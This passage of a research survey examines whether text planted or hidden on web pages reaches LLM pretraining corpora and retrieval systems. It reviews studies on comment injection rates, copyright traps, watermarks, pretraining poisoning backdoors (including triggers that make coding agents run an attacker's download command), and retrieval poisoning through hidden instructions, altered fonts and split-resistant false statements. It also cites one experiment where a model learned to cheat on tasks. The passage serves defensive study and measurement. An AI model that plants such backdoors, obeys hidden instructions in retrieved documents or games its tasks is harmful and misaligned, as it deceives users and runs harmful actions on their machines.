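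Other simplifications make planting text look easier than it is. The 3.4% figure covers pages with comment software, but many sites require an account, hold comments for approval or block suspected spam. A table in the paper's appendix reports that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them without an account. The table's totals don't match the sample described in the main text, so the 23% is only a rough guide. Counting only pages that accept comments without an account would reduce the overall chance from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

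To avoid possible harm to real websites and their users, the researchers posted comments only to their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data. The default settings allowed anonymous comments, and a posted comment appeared in both the HTML and Resiliparse's output. This did not test the moderators and spam filters of live sites. HalfLife also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already fetched, so it leaves out the chance that someone deletes a new comment before the crawler returns.

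The paper compares the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is only 0.067%. This comparison is shaky because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. It also assumes that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section, which would be about 75 million pages in a crawl the size of November 2026's.

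The biggest uncertainty is probably the choice of pipeline. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three others and measured how much of several kinds of text survived each one:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Archived pages from the Nepenthes tarpit | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

The C4 pipeline kept about 75 times as many random pages as the DCLM pipeline. This ratio is imprecise because DCLM kept only about four of the 1,904 sampled pages (0.2%), but the pipelines still differ far too much for Dolma 3's 5.5% to serve as a general figure. All three pipelines keep only English, and just 28.1% of the random pages were in English, so the higher rates for Poison Fountain's text don't mean that the filters select for errors.

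The capture rate also depends on the pipeline. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, extracted its text with trafilatura and switched off the option to include comments. If the option works as intended, the capture rate for comments in that corpus would be close to zero. Companies that run their own crawlers may make different choices and rarely publish them. Common Crawl is a reasonable stand-in for these private crawlers, but nobody outside the companies can check how closely it matches them.

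### Why advertisements don't get through

Text planted in programmatic advertisements is unlikely to reach Common Crawl's archive, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Automated auctions fill these advertising slots only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

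Loading the pages in a browser barely helped. The researchers did this for 10,000 of the pages and waited for the ad auctions to finish. Three quarters of the ad slots then held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% held text inside the page, but it was either topic links generated by Google or stray code. P(captured) is therefore effectively zero for programmatic advertisements, which makes the product of the probabilities effectively zero too.

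The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that publishers insert themselves, which can be ordinary text in the page's HTML. One news publisher sent the bank's sponsored text, apparently of this kind, to visitors using AI crawlers' names.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters and planted one of four kinds of text in each. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

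| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated question | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the random characters and the repetition, because the model was prompted to write good English. It also removed most of the triggers, which were meaningless strings of letters. In the third test, the substance of the harmful answer survived 70.0% of the time, but without the trigger the answer would no longer work as a backdoor.

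About two thirds of the claims survived because paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning. In nearly half of those cases, paraphrasing also removed the question-and-answer format, leaving the claim in ordinary prose, where it was probably harder to spot. If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, a claim's estimated chance of inclusion would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. These figures come from one model and one prompt. A developer who told the model to leave out readers' comments might get a very different result.

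Rewriting would probably also remove most zero-width and lookalike characters, for the same reason it removed the random ones, although the study didn't test this. A hidden sentence in plain English is more like the claims.

### When the owner hides text on the page

Suppose a website's owner hides a false statement on one of the site's pages. No study has run HalfLife on this case, so the figures in the next table are estimates based on HalfLife's results. They are for a page that Common Crawl fetches and a corpus that uses Dolma 3's filters.

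| Term | Visible comment on another site | Hidden text on the owner's page | Basis for the hidden-text figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injectable | 3.4% | 100% | The owner controls the page |
| Captured: HTML comment or header | Not applicable | 0% | Extractors drop both |
| Captured: paragraph that the extractor can't tell from visible text | 71.9% | 72–100% | Assumes it does at least as well as a reader's comment |
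| Not filtered | 5.5% | 5.5–14% | Assumes the page resembles those in HalfLife's sample; the upper figure is for a page in English |
| Included | 0.13% | 0%, or 4–14% | Product of the terms |

The first term changes most, because the page's owner doesn't need a comment form or a moderator's approval. This change alone raises the estimate about 30-fold.

The capture rate depends on where the text is. It is zero for text in HTTP headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found 55.5% of the AI instructions that site operators had placed in Common Crawl's pages. It is probably also zero for paragraphs with an obvious inline hiding style. For a paragraph hidden through an external stylesheet, 71.9% may be too low, because a site owner can put the paragraph in the article itself, whereas extractors often discard comment sections. The 100% figure is the upper limit.

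Hiding a short passage shouldn't affect filtering, because the filters process only the extracted text. The upper figure of 14% leaves out the English filter, which a page in English should nearly always pass, and is the product of the other two pass rates (0.288 × 0.471). This assumes that English pages pass those two filters as often as the pages in HalfLife's sample did, though they may well pass more often. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 33.2% of random English pages survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. If the hidden passage is longer than the visible text, the filtering results depend mostly on the hidden passage, and none of these figures applies.

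The nearest real-world check comes from the public maze that the developer of Nepenthes runs. Its text is visible, but it is meant for crawlers and sits on the owner's own site. A rebuilt version of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb contained 36 of these pages, so about one should have reached the published corpus. Zhang and colleagues found exactly one when they searched the corresponding parts of FineWeb, which hold more than 443 million documents. A single page can't confirm a rate of 3.0%, but the match is a good sign that such simulations are roughly right. A coherent page with one false sentence should survive filtering more often than the maze pages, which are nonsense throughout.

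All of this applies only if the crawler fetches the page and receives the planted text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login. Five of the eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues followed up had left no tarpit or poisoned text in Common Crawl: one blocked AI crawlers, one generated its text by script, one returned only "too many requests" messages, one served ordinary blog pages, and one did not appear in Common Crawl at all.

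A site owner also has less reach than a commenter, who can post on thousands of unrelated sites. The 4–14% chance is for a single page, and copying the same text across a large site adds little if deduplication removes the copies.

When a site's owner plants the text, a corpus builder who identifies the site can remove everything on it by blocking the domain. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports a filter that excludes the Pravda network's sites along with other domains under EU sanctions. The model's developers believed no one had done this before when training a language model. When the planted text is a single comment on a recipe blog, blocking the domain would also remove the recipes.

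## Do models learn from planted text, and how little is enough?

Planted text that gets into a corpus may still have no effect on the model. A false sentence about Mill Lane Bakery would be one among billions, and training on it might not change the model in any way a customer would notice. Researchers study this by adding text to a training set, training a model on it, and looking for a difference. Most of these experiments used visible text. The experiments closest to hidden text come from people who want to protect their work.

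### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have sometimes added a fake street to their maps to detect copying by rivals. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a language model. They inserted a trap at random points in each of 7,500 public-domain books. Each trap was a passage unique to its book, and another language model generated most of them. A partner team then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code that included the books.

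To find out whether the model had learned a trap, the researchers measured its loss on the passage, which is low when a model predicts the text well. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so they divided this loss by that of a second model that hadn't trained on the traps. They did the same for passages made the same way but kept out of the training data.

They reported the results as an AUC (area under the curve). If each passage that was in the training data is paired with each one that wasn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the training passage has the lower score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

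| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with many copies left a clear trace. Even for a passage of 100 tokens (about 75 words) with 1,000 copies, the guess is wrong for one pair in four. The training run also went through the books twice, so the model was trained on each of those passages 2,000 times. To test whether shorter traps failed because they were unrelated to the surrounding books, Meeus and colleagues also repeated genuine 50-token excerpts 100 times. The AUC was 0.492, which is close to chance. Among the traps with 100 tokens and 1,000 copies, oddly worded passages were easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the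 least predictable.

The traps in this experiment were visible to anyone reading the books. The researchers also suggested that publishers could hide traps on web pages. They put one in an invisible HTML element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the software behind Common Crawl's crawler, collected it. But a crawler saves everything the server sends, so this test doesn't show whether an extractor would have kept the element.

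The low AUCs suggest that a small model trained on a lot of text barely memorizes a sentence repeated a hundred times, which is mildly reassuring about poisoning. But they measure only memorization of exact wording. A thousand differently worded claims that the bakery closes at noon might change the model's answers even if it memorized none of them individually.

Traps are also vulnerable to deduplication, because many pipelines delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, therefore tested "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ in some of their tokens. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each with ten versions of a 100-token trap. Ten identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, copies with four changed tokens gave 0.87, and copies with 32 changed tokens gave 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59.

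These figures are higher than the ones from pretraining because fine-tuning on a small set of books has a stronger effect, so only the comparison between them applies to pretraining. That comparison suggests that a model combines overlapping fragments, and that deleting exact duplicates leaves much of the fragments' combined influence. Near-copies also often occur by accident. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated passages in the Pile, an older open corpus, had at least one near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer.

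### Watermarks in random strings and lookalike letters

A publisher with one trap and an AUC of 0.75 has weak evidence against a particular company. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) introduces a test that a single owner can use with a known false alarm rate.

Suppose the bakery adds a random string of characters to the end of every recipe on its site. Later it measures a model's loss on that string and on 1,000 other strings generated in the same way. If the model never trained on the recipes, the loss on the bakery's string should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. If only ten of the 1,000 have a lower loss, the probability of ranking that low by chance is about 1%. The researchers also expressed the gap between the string's loss and the average in standard deviations. A loss about two standard deviations below the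 average corresponds to a probability of roughly 5% or less.

Their second watermark is hidden text. They picked 28 letters whose lookalikes appear identical in two common browser fonts, then randomly chose which letters to swap, separately for each word. The altered words produce unusual tokens, from which the model can learn which of the possible versions the owner used.

Wei and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 100 million tokens that included 256 documents with lookalike characters. They could detect that a model had trained on the lookalikes about as reliably as they could for a random string of 20 characters. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a pattern during pretraining that human readers can't see. Unlike random strings, though, the lookalikes weakened one another when several owners used them to mark their documents, because the training data then contained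 most of the possible spellings.

To test a large model, the researchers used strings that happened to be in its training data already. BLOOM-176B, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters, was trained partly on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Some posts contain cryptographic hashes, which look like random strings. The researchers compared BLOOM's loss on those hashes with its loss on new random strings of the same kind, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. One long hash with only 12 occurrences stood out by ten standard deviations. Two others with many occurrences were hard to detect because nearly all their copies were in one document.

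The BLOOM result shows that a large model can learn a string from a modest number of copies in a real web corpus. In the copyright trap experiment, 100 copies of a 50-token passage left almost no trace in CroissantLLM, but BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters and trained on about a ninth as many tokens, and both differences make memorization easier. The hashes were also spread over more documents than the traps, which sat in one book each. The BLOOM result doesn't show that a large model can learn lookalikes this way, because the hashes were in plain view and the lookalike tests used only small models.

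Later work has moved away from hidden marks. In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) argue that random strings and lookalikes are too easy to find and remove. Their method replaces words that are hard for a model to predict with even less predictable synonyms, so that "quick" might become "speedy". The watermark contains no hidden text, because every word is visible and only the choice of words is secret. They tested it on seven models, with continued pretraining for the three smallest and fine-tuning for the others. They needed six marked records to establish that a dataset had been in the training data, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. The watermark also survived instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

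### From a trace to a change in behaviour

A trap works if training makes one passage slightly more predictable to the model. Poisoning has to change what the model writes, and the change usually has to survive further training. Before release, developers put a model through post-training, typically supervised fine-tuning on good example answers followed by a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They choose this later data carefully, so an outsider who plants text on the web needs its effects to last through clean post-training.

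In the poisoning experiments below, researchers added visible plain text directly to the training data. The results should also apply to a paragraph hidden by a stylesheet, because the model receives it as ordinary text. They may not apply to messages written in zero-width or tag characters.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from the first Dolma corpus. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens and imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then gave each model clean fine-tuning and DPO. They tested four kinds of poison separately:

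| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the user's or developer's text, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, and leaked more than a hand-written attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or a false fact, over the alternative | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

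Without the trigger, the model poisoned to produce gibberish behaved like a clean one, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. Poisoning meant to make models answer harmful requests did not make them more dangerous, but their replies often became incoherent when the trigger was present.

The fourth behaviour is most like the case of false opening hours on a hidden line. It needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers measured it by comparing the probabilities the model gave two prepared answers. A shift in those probabilities is a real effect, but it doesn't always mean the model would make the false claim in its own words.

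A dose of 0.1% is an enormous amount of text for a single attacker to plant. It came to 100 million tokens in this experiment. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, it would be 18.5 billion, or about 370 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues lowered the dose for the gibberish behaviour in steps and found that it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They didn't run the same test for the other three behaviours because pretraining is expensive.

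### A fixed number of documents

These doses are percentages. If an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned text, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents added to the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a long run of random tokens. The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

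Planting 250 documents was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, but planting 100 was not. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest one, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

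The most important finding about dose is that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the corpus, but this finding has limits. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and the backdoor slowly faded when they continued training Pythia on clean text. They also trained most models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and none on more than about 40. CroissantLLM was trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models this long because it improves them without making them more expensive to run, and 250 documents may not be enough for such a model.

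Applying the 250-document figure to web comments, as Graf and colleagues did, is also a problem because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and a planted comment has about 50. If the amount of text matters, and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the finished corpus to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents. At the roughly 4% chance of inclusion implied by HalfLife, the attacker would have to publish about 210,000 comments, compared with 6,300 if 250 comments in the corpus are enough. No one has tested which figure is closer. The same uncertainty applies to a site owner who hides one short paragraph on each page.

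### Preferences that fade after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text in the style of their planted comments, which favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroen over Renault. For each of three pairs, they wrote 60 questions with biased answers, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text from Dolma 3, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned the models on clean data.

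The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model | Dose | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
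| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest model, using a hundred times as much planted text less than doubled the shift. After instruction tuning, little of the shift remained at any dose, and with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a change of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance. Text without labels such as "Q:" and "A:" had even less effect, shifting the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 afterwards. A hidden sentence in ordinary prose also lacks these labels, so this result is probably the best guide to its effect.

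The shifts before instruction tuning support the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share. The researchers used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a dose of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at 0.001%. The smaller model shifted by 9.5 points and the larger one by 11.1, although planted text made up a tenth as much of the larger model's training data.

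The experiment favored the attacker by repeating the planted texts many times. At a 0.1% dose, the largest model's training data contained about 52 million planted tokens from only 40 short texts, so each text must have appeared more than 20,000 times. This repetition may also explain why higher doses had so little additional effect.

It isn't clear why preferences survived post-training in the 2024 experiment but mostly disappeared here. The earlier study used larger models, different post-training data, and a hundred comparisons instead of three. Both studies had the model choose between prepared answers. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the fading they saw as models grew may not continue in much larger models.

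### Backdoors that run commands

Many models now work as agents that run commands on a user's computer, where poisoning could do much more harm than a biased answer about aeroplanes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

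The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned text. One imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the harmful command, and the other stated in ordinary documents, such as technical notes, that the command belonged with the trigger. They also compared two triggers, a rare string of symbols and file paths containing a particular company's name. An attacker would have to place the rare string where the agent would read it, but the paths could occur naturally on that company's computers.

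Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiments. The table shows the results after all post-training, for poison written as ordinary documents. A test counted as a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance of success on any single attempt was lower.

| Model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
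| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Imitated conversations were far less effective, at 3.2% and 0.0% for the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a false belief intact. The poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the prompt had no trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

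The backdoor hardly showed before post-training, because the models hadn't yet learned to act as agents. It appeared during fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Graf and colleagues instead found a strong effect before instruction tuning and a weak one afterwards. Post-training evidently doesn't affect all poison in the same way, so testing a model before post-training can miss a backdoor or exaggerate a bias.

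The attack nearly vanished at lower doses. With the rare string as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 20.0% of test prompts at a dose of 0.1%, on 0.8% at 0.01%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The researchers attributed the higher success rate at the smallest dose to chance, since they trained only one model at each of the lower doses. They didn't test lower doses with the more effective file-path trigger.

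The documents that worked best were ordinary prose, as a hidden paragraph would be, although this poison wasn't hidden text. The result also shows that an attacker doesn't need an unusual string in the training data, which a filter could look for.

### Teaching a response that isn't in the data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a planted behaviour that its training data does not contain. They wanted to trace the use of a dataset, as watermarks do. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and left both out of the data.

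During training, each passage shifts the model's parameters slightly in some direction. The researchers calculated the direction in which the secret prompt and response would shift them, then searched for other sequences that would shift them in nearly the same direction. They added these sequences to the training data and trained new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Given the secret prompt, the models ranked the tokens of the secret response among their most likely continuations far more often than expected by chance. The planted sequences made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models' scores on standard tests did not change.

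Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the dataset's owner knows the other developer's tokenizer and model architecture, which an ordinary web user would not. They planted plain text, and the secret response is harmless by itself. Their result applies here mainly as a warning for anyone who searches a corpus for bad behaviour, since the text that causes it may look unrelated.

Expressed in tokens, the smallest effective doses in these five studies are surprisingly close together:

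| Study | Largest model | Smallest dose with an effect | Planted tokens | Effect in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.001% | 1 million | Gibberish after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 250 documents | 420,000 | Gibberish before post-training |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | About 520,000 | Preference shift of 11.2 points, then 2.3 after instruction tuning |
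| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 | Harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts each |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Under 0.005% | Under 500,000 | A secret response the owner can detect |

Half a million tokens is about 375,000 words, or four novels. The studies agree on this figure partly by chance, because of the doses the researchers chose, and two of them tested nothing lower, so it isn't a threshold. The results do suggest that an attack needs far less text than percentages imply. In a corpus like FineWeb, half a million tokens would be one token in 37 million. But the largest training set in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, about a seventieth of FineWeb, and no one has published a test at FineWeb's size.

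### Doubts about PermaFrost

*Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) claims more than its experiment can support. It describes an attack called PermaFrost, in which someone spreads small pieces of poisoned text over many websites and waits for Common Crawl to collect them. The paper reports no crawling or pretraining. The researchers considered poisoning at pretraining scale infeasible to study directly, so they fine-tuned six already trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

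The training examples included each harmful request twice, once alone with a refusal as the answer and once with a visible trigger and a harmful answer. This is about the most direct way to teach a backdoor, and it assumes the attacker controls data that outsiders normally can't touch. A strong result would therefore have been weak evidence about hidden text on the web.

The result wasn't strong. The researchers gave each model the same requests with and without the trigger and counted how often the response changed:

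| Model | Refusal became compliance | Compliance became refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

A working backdoor should produce changes in the first column and almost none in the second. The two kinds of change are about equally common here, and in three of the six models the trigger made refusal more likely overall. Averaged over all six, the trigger raised compliance by about half a percentage point. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of change rare and attribute it to inconsistencies in the training data.

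Chance is a simpler explanation. The researchers generated the responses with some randomness, so a model might refuse a borderline request once and answer it the next time, with or without a trigger. The percentages also seem to come from only about 33 requests per model, so one changed response would move a figure by three points. Running the requests twice without the trigger would have shown how often responses change by chance.

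The paper also describes differences in the models' internal calculations when the trigger turns a refusal into compliance. Those differences may be real, but a model's calculations will differ between refusing and complying whatever caused the change. The numbers provide little evidence that the trigger worked, and no evidence that text on websites could have planted it.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

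In the experiments on dose, adding clean data made little difference to a backdoor or slowly weakened it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data strengthened the backdoor.

In their main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, which contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these answers never replied in German. They then mixed in 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72.0% of everyday questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

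Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0% German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both a number list and the name Michael, so either could explain the German influence. Training on the poison alone tends to link the influence to the number lists, so it doesn't appear when Michael asks for a story. The clean examples contain number lists without the influence, which makes the name the better explanation. Unrelated clean data doesn't provide this contrast, and adding it weakened the effect.

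The German experiment relies on the fact that a model can pick up traits from another model's unrelated output if both started from the same parameters. Someone planting text on the web couldn't count on that, but the researchers found the same pattern without relying on this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 answers that gave outdated names for American birds, again with the name Michael in each request. Afterwards, 8.1% of the model's answers to Michael on general subjects sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 answers with current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

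A third experiment involved a more serious harm. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks when instructed only to get a passing grade. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%.

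These experiments all used fine-tuning, and none used hidden text. The number lists were in plain view, but nobody could have told from reading them that they would make a model speak German. Clarke and colleagues used poison at shares of several percent, thousands of times higher than the smallest effective doses in pretraining, so the effect may not occur in pretraining at all. But a web corpus contains clean text on almost every subject, which might supply the contrast for some planted text. Someone who tests a suspicious batch of documents by training a model on that batch alone could therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the documents are safe.

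## What does hidden text do in search and retrieval systems?

A planted sentence is one among billions in a pretraining corpus, but a retrieval system gives the model only a few passages with each question. If one of those passages contains the bakery's hidden December notice, the notice may be one of about twenty sentences the model receives.

### Why retrieval is a shorter route than training

An attacker needs far fewer documents to poison a retrieval system than to poison pretraining. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in pretraining, but *DenialRAG* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single planted document made a retrieval system give a chosen wrong answer. The document can also take effect as soon as the system indexes it.

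Retrieval systems also often lack the heavy filtering that web corpora go through. Only about one in 18 pages in Graf and colleagues' test passed Dolma 3's filters. A company that indexes its own wiki has good reason not to filter this heavily, since an employee may need a three-line page about holiday closures. But the index may also hold text the company doesn't control. *DenialRAG* lists web pages, Wikipedia edits, shared documents and third-party imports. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that these systems continuously take in new material and automatically insert what they retrieve into the prompt, where the model may treat it as trusted.

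Such an attack has a narrower reach because it affects only people whose questions bring up the planted text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for success: the planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it must then change the model's answer. Hidden text can fail at either step, or earlier, when the system prepares the document.

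### Loading the document

A data loader first opens each file and turns it into text, which is the same job that extractors do for pretraining, and it has the same weakness. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular loaders with 19 ways of adding hidden text to Word, HTML and PDF files or garbling the text already there. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 combinations. That rate covers only the loaders, not the answers, but the paper also reports high success rates on six complete retrieval systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

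Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the researcher Bargury shared a document to a Google Drive account. The document looked like a company's policy on meetings, but it also contained 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT in white, size-one type. The user only asked ChatGPT to summarize a recent meeting.

Some methods don't need hidden elements. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, altered web fonts, the files that define the shape a browser draws for each character code. With an altered font, a page can display one sentence while its code contains another. A check for tiny or pale type would miss this, because the text is large, dark and visible. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) showed that the text that software extracts from a PDF can also differ in any way from what a reader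 sees. To catch either trick, a system would have to compare the code with an image of the page.

Retrieval can also expose a model to HTML comments and HTTP headers, which extractors remove from pretraining data. A system that gives its model a page's full HTML includes the comments, and one that passes on the server's whole response includes the headers too.

### Splitting it into passages

The system next cuts the text into passages. Mu and colleagues explain that overly long passages blur the main point, while overly short ones lose their meaning. A simple splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens, so it can easily cut a sentence in half.

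Suppose the bakery's page contains the hidden sentence "Mill Lane Bakery has stopped selling rye bread", and the splitter cuts it after "has". Neither passage is likely to mislead a customer, because the first omits what the bakery has done and the second, which begins "stopped selling rye bread", omits the bakery's name.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, argue that researchers overlooked this problem because they tested attacks on documents too short to split. In their tests, the best system used passages of 128 tokens and retrieved three at a time. Splitting a document into passages of that size would cut a randomly placed 40-token text about 30% of the time. The strongest earlier attack they tested used texts averaging 115 words, or roughly 150 tokens, which is too long for one passage.

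The protection is weak because an attacker can prepare for it. The researchers trained a small language model to write false statements of about 31 words that still worked if the splitter cut them in two. On questions about the Harry Potter books, these statements produced the chosen wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the strongest earlier attack. Without the training for realistic conditions, success fell to about 60%.

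Many developers also let neighbouring passages overlap so that ordinary sentences keep their context. This preserves planted sentences too. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) used an overlap of 128 tokens between neighbouring passages, so any text up to that length appears whole in at least one of them. Varying passage length from 256 to 768 tokens changed the success of the paper's attacks by at most 2.2 percentage points.

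### Indexing the passages

A keyword index records which words each passage contains. Invisible and lookalike characters can do the most damage here, because a search for the normal spelling of a word may miss passages that contain the altered one.

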